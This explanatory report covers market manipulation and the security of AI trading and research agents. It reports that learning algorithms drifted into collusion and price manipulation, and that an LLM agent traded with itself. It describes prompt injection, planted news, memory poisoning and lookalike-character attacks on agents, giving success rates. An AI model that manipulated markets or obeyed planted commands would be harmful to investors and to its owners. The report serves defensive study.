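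A New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in 2024. On 23 May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud (Bloomberg Law, *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case*, 2025). The Justice Department then had to decide whether to retry him on the commodities charges.

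Those two convictions failed because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and the government had not shown enough of a connection to New York. The court did not find that his trading was lawful. The wire fraud charge failed for a reason that matters more to people who use automated traders. According to the law firm WeirFoulds, the court found that Eisenberg could not have made "false representations" to influence Mango's contract because the contract ran automatically.

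WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court judged the MNGO purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the broader market, and that Mango's own rules were irrelevant to that question. So the decision doesn't mean that a platform's code determines what is legal. But someone who tricks a trading agent may likewise never have made a false statement to a person, so a prosecutor might do better with a manipulation charge than a fraud charge.

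### Algorithms that learn to manipulate

Sarao and Eisenberg acted deliberately, but a program that learns by trial and error could arrive at similar behavior without anyone intending it. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), a paper published by the European Central Bank, summarizes two simulation studies he carried out with Winston Dou and Yan Ji.

Their algorithms use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each algorithm keeps a table with an expected payoff for every action in every situation, and updates an entry each time it tries that action:

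new entry = (1 − weight) × old entry + weight × latest result

In the simulated market, several algorithms receive information about an asset's value and trade alongside noise traders, a market maker and long-term investors who don't respond to the information. For each algorithm, the latest result includes the profit from the trade and an estimate of later profits. At first the algorithm often tries actions at random, and over time it increasingly picks the action with the best entry.

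An example with invented numbers shows why buying fewer shares can be more profitable. Two algorithms learn that a $10 share is worth $11.20. Every 100 shares they buy raises the price by 10 cents, and both pay the final price.

| First buys | Second buys | First's profit | Second's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | $160 | $160 |
| 400 | 300 | $200 | $150 |
| 300 | 300 | $180 | $180 |

Each trader earns more by buying 400, whatever the other does, so two traders who consider only the current round both buy 400 and earn $160 each. A cartel would hold both to 300. The price would then stop at $10.60 instead of $10.80, so everyone else would trade at a price further from the true value.

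Goldstein reports that the algorithms, which never communicated with each other, settled on this kind of restraint when the market had very little noise or a lot of it, but not in between.

When there is little noise, an algorithm can tell from the price that another has cheated by buying too much. The algorithms learned to punish this by trading aggressively for a while whenever the price passes some threshold. In the example, a cheating algorithm gains $20 once but loses $20 in each round of punishment, so two rounds leave it with a net loss.

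When there was a lot of noise, the cause was a learning error that Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity." Suppose an algorithm's entry is $160 for buying 400 shares and $150 for buying 300, and one purchase of 400 loses $300 through bad luck. If the new result has a weight of 0.1, the entry for 400 drops to $114. The algorithm switches to 300 shares and may never try 400 often enough to correct the error. Bad luck causes bigger losses on larger trades, so the algorithm tends to abandon aggressive strategies. If its rival makes the same mistake, both earn $180.

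The second study gave the algorithms some ability to plan ahead and added traders who follow price trends. When good news raised the asset's value, the algorithms together pushed the price above that value, then sold as the price fell back, at the expense of the trend followers. The agent in the earlier example that bought because a pension fund had moved the price would be vulnerable to the same strategy.

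Goldstein argues that doubts about whether laboratory results carry over to the real world hardly apply here, because algorithms, unlike human subjects, don't know that they are in an experiment. That is a good answer to the worry that subjects act differently when watched, but it doesn't show that the simulated market is enough like a real one. A table of payoffs is useful only if similar situations recur. In real markets, competitors come and go, firms retrain their programs, and a rival's punishment is hard to distinguish from the many other causes of a price move. A firm can run millions of practice rounds in a simulator, but restraint learned there is profitable only if its real competitors have learned to respond in the same way.

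Researchers can't yet settle the matter with market data because, as Goldstein notes, they don't know which traders use which algorithms. *Spoofing and Manipulating* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) comes closest to a test on real conditions. It derives conditions under which a learning algorithm will start to manipulate the order book through a sequence of individually harmless orders, and concludes that conditions on Nasdaq favor such manipulation. This shows that the incentive exists, but not that any firm's algorithm has acted on it.

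Goldstein thinks regulators who look for communication or intent may have to change their approach. The AFM holds that a firm remains accountable for whatever its models do. It also warns that retraining can undo earlier safeguards, and wants firms to record each retraining and each change to a model's objective. Under the US definition of spoofing, a prosecutor would have to find a person who intended to cancel the orders. An owner who saw the pattern in the logs and left the program running would be easier to charge than one who never checked them.

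These results concern algorithms that learn from their own profits, which most LLM agents don't do while they trade. Nandi and colleagues gave two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, legitimate tasks in 1,680 simulated sessions, either buying a set quantity or acting as a market maker. The software checked every order for spoofing patterns and for trades in which the agent was both buyer and seller. Such trades can create a false impression of activity and are illegal if done for that purpose.

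The study found no spoofing patterns. All the alerts were for agents trading with themselves while market making, when a new order matched one of the agent's own earlier quotes. Without controls, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions, compared with 2 of 30 when its instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Checks that rejected such orders prevented all of these trades, but the checks and limits on order size and number together reduced Sonnet's completed trading by about 15 percent. Sonnet refused all 240 explicit requests to design a spoofing strategy.

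Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes and gave the model about a dozen decisions, with no training between sessions. The experiment therefore shows that these two models don't start out spoofing when given an honest task, but not what a model would do after months of training to maximize trading profit, the situation Goldstein's simulations describe.

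## Planted news and hidden commands

A person who can get a false story in front of traders needs very little capital and no false orders. Eisenberg, by contrast, needed money to force a price, and a spoofer risks having false orders filled.

### Two hoaxes

In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student, was losing money on a short sale of Emulex stock. According to the SEC's *Litigation Release No. 16671* (2000), he had sold 3,000 shares at an average price of $80, but the price rose above $113, leaving him with a paper loss of more than $97,000. On the evening of 24 August he emailed a release to Internet Wire, a press release distributor where he had recently worked, using a false name and claiming to act for Emulex. The release said that the SEC was investigating Emulex's accounting, that the chief executive had resigned, and that the company would restate a profit as a loss.

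The prices in this timeline come from the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001).

| Eastern time, 25 August 2000 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:30 a.m. | Internet Wire issues the false release |
| 10:13 | A news service runs a headline based on it |
| 10:13 to 10:29 | 2.3 million shares trade, and the price falls from $103.94 to $43.00 |
| 10:29 | Nasdaq halts trading after Emulex tells it the release is false |
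| Close | The shares end the day at $105.75 |

Emulex's $2.2 billion loss of market value was temporary, but people who sold while the price was falling didn't get their money back. The SEC's *Litigation Release No. 16857* (2001) puts investors' losses at $110 million. Jakob closed his bet just before trading was halted, bought 3,500 shares minutes later, and made more than $241,000 in total. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison.

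The SEC dates the start of the collapse to when the news service repeated the release, 43 minutes after it became public. Traders gave the story more weight once it came from a source they were used to reading.

The false tweet from the Associated Press's account in April 2013 took effect faster. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stocks surge after fake tweet scare* reports that the tweet appeared at 1:08 p.m. and that the Dow Jones index immediately fell from 14,697 to 14,554, about 1 percent. The Associated Press (2013) announced at 1:12 that hackers had taken over the account, and the Dow recovered within about five minutes of the tweet.

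### False evidence and false instructions

Both hoaxes were planted news, meaning false information placed where traders would read it as evidence. An LLM agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the text it reads contains commands meant to change the agent's behavior.

Suppose an agent holds shares in the small company from the earlier order book, and its owner has told it to sell on serious bad news. If someone posts a false report that regulators are investigating the company, the agent sells, as its owner instructed. An attacker could instead hide a command in a web page, telling the agent to do something its owner never asked for. This attack works only if the model treats the hidden text as an instruction, which can happen because the model receives its instructions and its reading material as one stream of text and relies largely on its training to tell them apart.

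An agent that never obeys a stranger's commands can still trade on planted news. Such news usually makes the agent trade at the market price, so the owner loses the difference between that price and a fair one, plus trading costs. A hidden command can call for any action the agent's tools allow. If the agent can send money out of the account, as Lobstar Wilde could, the owner may lose the whole balance.

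### Planted news against a test agent

In their October benchmark, Wang and Saxena compare the two attacks on the same agent. The agent follows price trends and consists of about 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. At each decision, it reads daily prices, technical indicators, its position and the news, then answers buy, sell or hold with a number of shares. The researchers ran it on 15 American stocks, with and without an attacker's text in the news, for about 10,000 decisions in all.

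attack success rate = runs in which the decision changed ÷ all runs with the attack

A decision counted as changed if the action or the number of shares differed from the agent's answer without the attack. To rule out random variation in the model's answers, the researchers repeated the decision 150 times without the attack, and the answer never changed.

| What the attacker added | Decisions changed |
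|---|---|
| A specific false event | 79% |
| A fake panel of technical indicators | 65% |
| One conclusion credited to several sources | 62% |
| A few selected indicators | 53% |
| A vague claim about market mood | 51% |
| All planted news | 62% |
| Commands of four kinds | 14% |

Two of the false events, each described in about 30 words, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. Each was a scandal involving a senior executive.

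The gap between 62 and 14 percent is large, but the benchmark somewhat overstates it. One of the four kinds of command targeted the agent's tools, and this agent has none. Excluding that kind raises the rate for commands to 16 percent. The categories also overlap a little, because the items with selected indicators included an instruction to decide on those indicators alone.

A more important limitation is that the test counts a command as successful only if it changes a trade, so it could not detect a command that stole money or data. The 14 percent result shows that an agent with a narrow task mostly ignores crude commands to trade differently, but it doesn't show that commands are the smaller danger for an agent with a wallet.

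A manipulated decision can still make money. In a two-month backtest on six stocks, the researchers fed the agent false good news throughout, and accounts that started with $10,000 ended an average of $1,309 better off than without the attack. Most of that gain came from one stock, Micron. False bad news left the accounts $309 worse off on average. The attacker determined what the agent bought, but the profit or loss depended on how prices then moved. False good news also made drawdowns an average of 7.9 percentage points deeper, exposing the accounts' owners to a risk they had not chosen.

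### Credibility and the agent's position

The agent seemed to judge a report by how it was written. Removing either the named source or the urgent wording from one of the successful reports cut its success rate from 100 percent to zero, although the claim was the same. Describing a report as unconfirmed reduced the rate by 60 to 80 percent.

This is the paper's most quoted result, but it is based on little data. The researchers tested each report on a single stock. They ran each wording five times, but at a setting that makes the model's answers nearly identical, so five runs are not much better than one. Wang and Saxena also point to a study of forecasting models by Lu and Zhang, in which changing the supposed publisher of a planted article made no difference.

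The agent checked which company a story was about, and reports that named a different company changed only 7 percent of decisions. A false report still worked every time when it appeared among 240 routine headlines. None of those headlines contradicted the false report, so the test doesn't show what an agent does when it reads both a claim and a denial.

Whether an attack worked also depended on what the agent was about to do. The fake indicator panel changed 91 percent of decisions when the agent would otherwise have done nothing, but only 12 percent when it was about to buy, because its real indicators already supported the purchase. Similarly, a false report of strong earnings changed 71 percent of decisions and a false report of weak earnings changed 22 percent, because an agent that owns no shares often has no way to act on bad news.

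When the agent already owned shares, no attack changed its decision, because the test agent sold whatever it held at the next decision anyway. This result therefore doesn't show resistance to attacks. The benchmark leaves out the case most like Emulex, in which an agent holds a stock and reads that the company is in trouble.

The main results also come from one small model with one set of instructions, working on daily prices. An agent with minute-by-minute data could notice that a supposedly dramatic report had not moved the price. It could also react to a drop in price caused by other traders selling on the same report.

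### Larger models and teams of agents

The researchers repeated five of the strongest attacks on two larger OpenAI models. The table shows results for five stocks, with three runs each. The last column covers all five attacks, two of which were specific false events.

| Model | Specific false event | Fake indicators | Fake agreement | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
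| GPT-4o | 93% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o rejected the fake indicators and the fake agreement, which the researchers attribute to the model detecting that they contradicted its real data. False events, which contradicted none of the data the model could see, worked 93 percent of the time. The executive scandals did not change the decisions of GPT-5, a reasoning model more than a year old by then, on the two stocks where it had no position. On three others, where it was already invested, the scandals changed between a third and all of its decisions.

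Unusually, these tests labeled the false item as adversarial text, which gave the model a reason to distrust it. In another test, the researchers compared labeled items with the same items presented as ordinary headlines. The attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0 percent with the label to 46 percent without it, so testing only with labeled attacks would have made Claude look immune. Without the label, the rates for three other models, from OpenAI and Google, were between 60 and 72 percent. The test used only three stocks and the 12 reports that had worked best on the original agent, so it doesn't measure how well an average hoax would work.

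Two of the three agent teams tested changed their decisions less often than a single agent, which did so 75 percent of the time. The rate was 28 percent when a news analyst, a risk reviewer and a trader worked in sequence, and 9 percent when three analysts reported separately to an aggregator that advised the trader. When three analysts debated for two rounds before the trader decided, it was 74 percent. The false story reached the team's internal reports in every run of all three designs. The aggregator weighed it against the other analysts' views and passed on a hedged summary, while the debate turned it into an apparent consensus.

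Wang and Saxena present the aggregator as the best defense they measured, with almost no false alarms. They tested for false alarms on eight stocks with ordinary news. The team made the same decisions as the single agent and traded only one of the eight. Wang and Saxena did not test the team on a true report of an executive's arrest. A team that discounts a false report of an arrest will probably discount a true one too, because nothing in its data distinguishes them.

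### Real hoaxes replayed

Wang and Saxena's September study fills one of the gaps in the benchmark, because its agents already owned shares. Three models each held 300 shares and read one of four hoaxes that had moved real markets: the Emulex release, the AP tweet, a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023, and a 2022 tweet from an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly. The Emulex release named the stock that the model held, and the researchers replaced President Obama's name in the AP tweet with his title. The table shows how often each model sold.

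| Hoax | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet | almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion | almost never | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the AP and Pentagon hoaxes, and in 307 of those 318 it wrote that the report needed confirmation. Holding would have been right in 2013, because the denial came four minutes later. But Luna sold everything on the Emulex release, which concerned the company whose shares it owned and appeared to come from that company. Luna may therefore give more weight to company announcements than to social media. The study included no true reports in the same form, so it cannot show whether Luna is good at spotting hoaxes or just slow to react to news about explosions.

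Gemini's result depended on whether the AP tweet named Obama, as the original did. With the name included, Gemini sold in only 28 percent of decisions, and in 98 of the 116 decisions in which it did not sell, its answer mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. With the name removed, it sold 96 percent of the time. Gemini was apparently relying on recall of the incident rather than assessing the claim, and recall does not help against a new hoax. Because of this look-ahead leakage, security tests that replay famous hoaxes can make a model look safer than it is.

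### Attacks on memory and account records

Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an attacker gets further into the system in *TradeTrap*. They ran two kinds of agent on past prices for about 100 Nasdaq stocks over one October, with a starting balance of $5,000. One agent chose its tools as it went, and the other followed fixed steps of analysis, decision and execution.

| What the researchers changed | Return, free choice of tools | Return, fixed steps |
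|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.8% | 0.9% |
| Added real news | 11.6% | not given |
| Added false news | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Reversed signals in its instructions | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Added false trades to its saved records | 1.9% | −0.2% |
| Misreported its current holdings | 9.8% | −61.0% |

Most of these differences are too small to interpret. The agent that read real news had an annual volatility of 30 percent, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 9 percentage points for a one-month return. The backtest also left out trading costs. *TradeTrap* reports that the fixed-step agent stayed close to its normal return under false news, but the clean runs in its other experiments returned only about 1 percent, so by that comparison the false news improved the agent's return.

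The 61 percent loss came from false position data. At every decision, the software showed the fixed-step agent that it still owned shares it had already sold, so the agent sold them again. Its account allowed short selling, so each extra sale added to a bet against a rising market. The other agent received data showing that it owned none of a certain stock, so it kept buying more. It made money, but only because the stock went up. Reading the position directly from the broker would prevent both errors, unless the attacker also controls that connection.

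When Yan and colleagues directly edited the instructions of the agent that could freely choose its tools, it traded 391 times instead of 47 and at one point put almost all its money in a single stock. They call this prompt injection, but an outsider who can only post on the internet would find it much harder to manipulate the agent, so the result isn't comparable to the 14 percent in Wang and Saxena's benchmark.

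Some attacks require control of only the headlines a trading system reads. Wang and Saxena describe a study by Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov in which the attacker altered one day of headlines by swapping letters for lookalike characters and adding invisible text. A person checking the feed would not have noticed the changes, but they cut a trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. That was the largest drop among the nine language models used to rate the headlines' tone. Ordinary code can remove hidden text and unusual characters before the model reads a headline, but it can't stop a false headline written in normal text.

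Text an agent reads can also end up in its memory. Wang and Saxena examined the seven published code releases and found that four save notes or retrieved documents to disk and later reuse them without checking their contents. TradingAgents keeps a log of its past decisions and the lessons it drew from them, and planted text could enter that log as a seemingly genuine entry. A false headline normally drops out of the news feed within days, but a false lesson in the log could influence trades for months after the headline is corrected. The researchers found these weaknesses by reading the code and did not report an attack that used them.

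Two of the seven releases also run model-written code on the owner's computer without isolating it from the rest of the system. In those two, a command hidden in a headline could affect the rest of the computer as well as cause a bad trade.

### How often hidden commands work

Recent tests of prompt injection give very different rates, and none of the following involved trading.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested agents on legal work by planting commands in material they had to read. The attacks succeeded 66 percent of the time against GPT-5.2 and 9.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.6. *LivePI* (2026) found success rates of 30 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 27 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex, but the rates depended heavily on where the command was. Commands in a group chat worked on all five models tested, while those in email worked between 2 and 20 percent of the time. An agent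 that follows investors' group chats would therefore be more exposed than one that reads only company filings.

Newer or more capable models aren't always safer. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and found an average attack success rate of about 20 percent. The rate was higher for GPT-5 (26 percent) than for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano (8 percent). A low rate may also reflect a model's limitations. *DTap* attributes one small model's relatively low rate to its limited context, which made it miss the planted text.

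The lowest figures come from Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 5, reported in July in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2 percent of the time. In 129 scenarios where the model used a web browser, attackers succeeded 3.7 percent of the time without extra safeguards, and never when one layer of software scanned incoming text and another blocked dangerous actions. These layers belong to Anthropic's own products, so a customer who uses their own software to connect the model to a brokerage account should expect a rate closer to 3.7 percent.

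A low success rate against a fixed set of attacks can also understate the risk, because a real attacker can keep trying. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a training method called PIPETTE that teaches an agent to check, before each action, whether it serves the user's request. Standard attacks succeeded against the trained agents less than 0.5 percent of the time. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times succeeded in up to 10 percent of a set of 40 especially difficult cases.

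More training examples did not necessarily help. The same researchers trained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks and another on 4,282. The worst of three new attacks succeeded against the first copy in 19 of 40 cases and against the second in 11. The larger collection seems to have contained mostly rewordings of the same few tricks. Forty cases is a small sample, but the pattern appeared in three of four such comparisons.

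Resisting hidden commands can keep an agent from finishing its work. PromptGuard, a detector that discards any document it flags, stopped slightly more attacks than PIPETTE in one test, but the agent using it finished only 16 percent of its real tasks. In *INFUSE*, Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed few commands, yet the share of tasks it completed fell from 75 to 53 percent under attack. If a research agent discards a company's accounts because someone tampered with the copy, it avoids the command but loses the figures. It is usually better to keep the document as data and restrict what the agent can do after reading it.

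### Why a filter cannot recognize a well-made lie

Filters can look for commands to spot prompt injection, because news reports do not normally give orders to their readers. Planted news has no such sign. Wang and Saxena argue that no filter that sees only the text can reliably separate a false report from a true one of the same form. The two can match in wording, length, named source and tone, and differ only in whether the event happened, which the text alone cannot establish.

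The argument can be put as a limit on any such filter:

share of fakes caught − share of true reports blocked ≤ difference between the two groups of text

The difference between false and true reports ranges from 0, when they follow the same patterns, to 1, when they have nothing in common. At 0, a filter that catches 90 percent of the false reports must also block 90 percent of the true ones.

Real filters can look much better than this. In an invented example, 5 of 1,000 headlines are fake, and a filter catches 90 percent of the fakes but wrongly flags 5 percent of the true headlines.

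| | Headlines | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| True | 995 | about 50 | about 945 |

The filter is right about 95 percent of the time, but only about one in twelve of the headlines it blocks is fake. Fakes are so rare that, even with a small error rate on true headlines, the filter blocks far more true headlines than fake ones.

The 50 true headlines that the filter blocks are also unlikely to be a random selection. The filter can do well overall because most news is routine and looks nothing like a hoax. But if 20 of the 995 true headlines report sudden scandals or disasters and are written just like the fakes, the filter can't tell the difference and blocks 90 percent of them, or 18. The other 32 mistakes are spread over 975 routine headlines. The filter's advertised error rate is 5 percent, but it would wrongly block 90 percent of the true headlines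 most likely to move a price.

It is unclear how far this applies to real hoaxes. Wang and Saxena infer that true and false reports are similar mainly from their small test of source names and urgent wording, and they did not train a filter on real examples of both. A filter could catch a careless hoax that contains spelling mistakes or impossible details. But Jakob knew what a press release should look like because he had worked at a press-release company, and language models now let anyone imitate the form.

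The harm from blocking true news depends on the agent. Wang and Saxena worry that a strict filter would keep an agent from seeing real events. This is a serious problem for an agent that tries to trade on breaking news, but one that takes four minutes to decide gains little from such news anyway, as the earlier $2 announcement example showed. For an agent that holds shares for months, stopping most of the fakes is worth the minor drawback of setting 50 headlines aside until someone confirms them.

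### Provenance and corroboration

An agent needs information from outside the text to do better than a text filter. Such information includes provenance, a verifiable record of where a report came from, and corroboration, confirmation by a second, independent source. In their reviews, Wang and Saxena found no design among the 15 that used both.

Provenance checks work best when a company can vouch for its own statements. For example, an agent could be barred from acting on a claimed change of chief executive until it finds a matching document in the SEC's filing system and records the filing number as proof. Jakob's email would have failed that test. Waiting for a filing can cause a long delay, though, because American companies generally have four business days to file a notice of such an event. Some true stories also have no filing at first, since a company being investigated for fraud,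 for instance, has little reason to announce it early.

Checking only the name of the source is a weak defense against planted news. The fake Emulex press release came through a real distributor, and the false AP tweet came from the real AP account. Wang and Saxena conclude that all four hoaxes they replayed would probably have passed such a check. A digital signature can show which account or key sent a message, but not whether a thief was using it or whether the message is true.

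Corroboration would have worked well against the AP hoax. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports that the message never appeared on AP's own news wire, which other media rely on. An agent that required the same story on the wire would have waited, and it would have read the denial four minutes later.

Counting outlets would have failed as a check on the fake Emulex release, as it would have for the United Airlines story, because several news organizations republished the release, all from Jakob's email. The release might well have passed the rule in Wang's benchmark, which counts a company's own release as confirmation. A message to Emulex would have exposed the fake, and Nasdaq halted trading in the stock after hearing from the company.

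Independence matters more than the number of sources. Suppose that when one outlet carries a false report, a second independently makes the same mistake only 1 time in 100. Requiring both outlets to carry a report would then stop 99 percent of the false ones. If the second outlet copies half of its stories from the first, the requirement would stop only about half. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, perfect corroboration removed the effect of a fake headline, but the protection weakened badly when corroboration failed for some of the agents.

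An attacker can also supply the second source. Someone with several accounts can post the same claim from each, and may be able to publish it on a website that looks like a local newspaper. An agent can make this harder by choosing in advance which sources can confirm which claims, such as the company or the SEC for a resignation, and a major news wire for an attack on a public building. It should not look for confirmation on pages the report points to, since the attacker may have written those as well.

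The agent also needs a way to follow up on claims it can't yet confirm. Luna sensibly answered that the AP and Pentagon reports needed confirmation, but a model that answers "hold" does nothing more until the software calls it again. The software has to save the unconfirmed claim, search for a second source, and send the claim back to the model with the result. It should also record when the claim expires, so that the agent doesn't later treat an unconfirmed report in its memory as fact.

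## Agents that research markets without trading

An agent that only writes reports has no order to fill, so it can take an hour to look for a second source. It can't lose money directly, but somebody can lose money later by using its forecast to buy shares, its market estimate to plan a factory, or its recommendation to choose a supplier.

### From a question to a report

Suppose a client asks how much Americans will spend on air purifiers in 2027. The best source is a trade body, which counted $2.0 billion in 2025 and expects growth of 28 percent over five years, or about 5 percent a year. The answer should be about $2.2 billion. The agent has to search for sources, select the ones worth reading, extract the numbers, calculate the answer and write it up. The table shows one possible fault at each step, assuming the agent does the other steps correctly.

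| Step | Fault | Answer for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Misses the 2025 figure and uses one from 2022, $1.6 billion, as if it were current | $1.8 billion |
| Selection | Keeps three articles that repeat a manufacturer's estimate of $3.5 billion, and drops the trade body's | $3.9 billion |
| Extraction | Copies a figure of $2.4 billion that includes Canada | $2.6 billion |
| Calculation | Applies the five-year growth rate to each year | $3.3 billion |
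| Writing | Presents the projection as recorded sales | $2.2 billion |

A client who receives an answer of $3.9 billion can't tell what went wrong, because the agent could have reached it by using the manufacturer's estimate or by combining the Canadian figure with the growth error. Finding the cause requires a record of the agent's results after each step.

### Right number, wrong account

In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) kept such a record for 540 questions about company filings. They tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a fixed set of 2,163 documents from the SEC's database. Each agent wrote up to six search queries, quoted the lines it needed, chose its formulas and wrote a short report.

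One question was how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which is the number reported in a filing for one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

The researchers call this error "right number, wrong account". They checked separately whether each number matched its source and whether it referred to the company, concept, period, unit and scope that the report claimed. Depending on the agent, 67.5 to 81.8 percent of failing claims passed the first check but failed the second. On questions about groups of firms, about 91 percent of claims passed the first check, but fewer than half passed the second.

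The first check counted some answers as the "right number" even though they were wrong. It ignores scale, so it passed Claude's "$0.54 million" for a balance of $542. It also passed correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. The questions were designed around traps, such as a form that switched from thousands of dollars to dollars in January 2023. In a separate test, six standard searches found all the necessary evidence for only 57 percent of questions. Agents would probably make fewer errors on easier questions with better search tools, but comparing digits with the source would still miss this kind of error.

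Software can catch more of these errors if it stores each number with its company, concept, period, unit and scope. It could then reject a figure for the United States and Canada in a calculation about the United States alone.

### How old a report is when someone uses it

Latency for a trading agent ends when the order reaches the market. A research agent sends no order, so the delay that matters runs from its data to the reader's decision:

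age at use = age of the data when the agent writes + time until someone acts on the report

Suppose an agent writes a report on a company on 1 November, the company announces poor results on 5 November, and an investor reads the report on 20 November and buys the shares. The report was out of date by then, even though every figure was correct when the agent wrote it and no order was delayed.

The first part of the delay often occurs before the data is published, so a faster model would not shorten it. Large American investment managers, for example, have 45 days after the end of each quarter to disclose their holdings, so in mid-May the latest public figures may still describe the end of December.

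An agent can also use an old figure when a newer one exists. DeepSeek gave Microsoft's long-term debt due within a year as $7,832 million at the end of fiscal 2026. That figure came from a first-quarter report. The correct figure was $9,227 million.

A report can reduce this problem by dating each figure and including when it should expire. A forecast of a company's earnings expires when the company next reports, while an estimate of a market's size may be useful for a year.

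### Scores on financial research tasks

*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, 2025) contains 537 questions about company filings, written by financial experts and ranging from finding a fact to building a financial model. Even the best models at the time struggled to answer more than half correctly, and spending more than $1 per question brought little improvement. These results date from August 2025, so they are a poor guide to how current models perform.

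The benchmark's full test set is private, so later developers often test on its public sample of only 50 questions, as *FinNextAssist* (2026) does. A score of 70 percent on that sample has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 57 to 83 percent, so a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

Other benchmarks grade whole reports. *FinDeepResearch* (2025) had at least two financial experts review every item on its grading list. According to *FinNextAssist*, the list has 15,808 items, covers 64 companies in eight markets, and tests skills from recognizing a figure to interpreting it.

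*Deep FinResearch Bench*, by Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues at JPMorganChase (2026), provides the most useful comparison with human work. It compares reports by four commercial research agents on 25 large American companies with professional analysts' reports from the same period in 2025. The table shows one of the two analyst firms.

| Measure | Best agent | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 4) | 2.31 (Gemini) | 2.84 |
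| Depth of analysis (1 to 4) | 3.00 (Gemini) | 3.73 |
| Quality of assumptions (1 to 4) | 2.00 (Gemini) | 1.91 |
| Error in revenue forecasts | 18.7% (Grok) | 10.6% |
| Error in operating income forecasts | 16.8% (OpenAI) | 5.3% |
| Error in free cash flow forecasts | 9.5% (Gemini) | 51.9% |
| Correct buy or sell advice after six months | 76.9% (OpenAI) | 53.3% |

The table makes the agents look better than they were because it shows the best result among the four for each measure, and no single agent did this well on all of them. The analysts were clearly better at forecasting revenue and operating income. Their overall forecast error was 17.1 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for Grok. That ranking depends on how the researchers combined the six forecasts, and Grok would be slightly ahead under a simple average.

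The agents' better investment advice is weak evidence of skill. Each source produced at most 50 reports, and advice counted as correct if the share price moved in the right direction. In a rising market, most advice to buy would count as correct regardless of its reasoning.

GPT-5 assigned the quality scores. In a small trial, it agreed with human experts on 80 percent of comparisons, while Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on only 31 percent, so the reliability of the scores depends heavily on the choice of AI judge. The agents ran on 2025 models, and newer models may write better reports.

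### Planted articles in a forecast

Planted news can mislead research agents as well as trading agents, but it changes a research agent's forecast instead of triggering an order. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 500 questions whose answers were already known and a collection of 17.4 million news articles. Its forecasting systems, which used small open models, searched the collection, rated articles for relevance and produced a probability.

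One fabricated article per question moved 56 percent of opposing forecasts across the 50 percent line, and ten moved 89 percent. For example, one system raised its estimate of the chance that the cryptocurrency company Tether would be insolvent in 2025 from 15 percent to 95 percent after reading five fabricated articles.

The false claims caused only part of this effect. Five balanced articles on the same topics raised 30 percent of one system's low forecasts above the line, and rerunning the system raised 12 percent. The forecasters were also inaccurate to begin with. Their average squared error was between 0.18 and 0.25, while answering 15 percent to every question would have given an error of 0.13.

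Stricter filtering made the systems easier to fool. A system that kept only the most relevant articles was more accurate without an attack. Under attack, however, 3.7 of the 5 articles it kept were fabricated, compared with 4.1 of 10 for a less strict system, because an article written to answer the question seems more relevant than ordinary news. An attacker didn't need to impersonate Reuters, since the publisher's name didn't affect the forecasts.

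Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, found that larger models are vulnerable too. After reading one fabricated article, five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, reversed 75 to 97 percent of the stock forecasts that had contradicted it. When the models repeated the forecasts without the article, they reversed 17 percent.

The agent has to find the article first, and a thorough search makes this more likely. Systems that searched once found it in 2 to 15 percent of runs. The researchers rebuilt two leading forecasting systems, the AIA Forecaster and one from xAI, both of which run many searches per question. The rebuilt versions found the article in about 90 percent of runs.

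The rebuilt systems searched an archive of only a few thousand passages, so the original systems might find such an article less often on the open web. But archive size may not matter much, because Lu and Zhang's systems retrieved 84 percent of the planted articles from a far larger collection.

Reading more sources reduces the influence of a false one. When researchers made sure the AIA Forecaster read a false article, it reversed 54 percent of its forecasts that had opposed the article's claim, compared with 80 percent for simple systems. A supervisor model also reviews the work of the system's ten agents. In 29 percent of attacked runs, the supervisor noted that the story came from a single report or was missing from other coverage. However, it could replace the agents' average forecast only when it was highly confident, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs.

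Average accuracy did not reveal the attack:

| Fabricated article pointed | Correct forecasts before | Correct forecasts after |
|---|---|---|
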